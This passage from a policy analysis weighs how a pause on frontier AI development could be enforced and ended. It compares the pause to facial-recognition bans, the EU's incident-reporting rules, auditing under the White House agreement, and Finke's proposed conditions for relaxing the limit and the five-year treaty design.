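Where city bans only stopped police from owning facial recognition software, officers could still ask other agencies to run searches. A pause that named five companies would have a similar gap if it didn't cover subsidiaries, contractors and companies that rent out computing. Rules on chips avoid much of this problem because they apply to any large cluster, no matter who owns it or pays to use it. They still don't apply in countries that don't join the agreement.

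In San Francisco and New Orleans, the police themselves decided what counted as a search they had to report. Independent reporting matters even more for a pause than for a city ban, because the public can't file a records request with a private company.

The European Union already requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, but this duty has the same weakness. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health site in June. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that uncertainty about what counts as reportable may be part of the reason. A pause would need an outside body with the power to investigate for itself and settle such questions.

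Under the White House agreement, the companies hire their own auditors, who may hesitate to displease a client. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and observes that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Thierer, who wants much less regulation than Karpf does, also distrusts the leading companies' motives. According to The AI Daily Brief, he called it outrageous for the two leading labs to seek limits on the whole sector. Inspectors who answered to governments would meet Karpf's objection, but probably not Thierer's, since he opposes the limits themselves.

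Written exit conditions are harder to transfer. Italy's list helped to end the ChatGPT suspension within weeks, largely because OpenAI could meet most of the conditions by publishing a notice or adding a form. A pause would need a test of whether more capable AI had become safe to build, and experts do not agree on one. None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed sets out the conditions under which its purpose is achieved and the whole treaty ends. Finke rates several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI:

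| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accurate about the risk? | Easy to verify? | Leaves states free to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single international AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

The rating for an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke admits that a quiet period under a pause is poor evidence that development would be safe without the pause. A state that wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose, and companies that wanted it to end would have good reason to report fewer incidents.

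Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not settled on conditions after five years, they could agree to extend the pause by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a state could leave earlier with four months' notice, a period based on how quickly a country outside the agreement could build a frontier data center.

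The weak point of this plan is that a single state could end the pause if an extension needs everyone's consent. That state would only have to reject every proposal until the five years are up. California's moratorium on facial recognition with police body cameras ended in a similar way, when legislators did not renew it. A treaty could instead keep the limit in place until the parties agreed to relax it, but fewer governments might sign it because they would have less freedom to change their minds.
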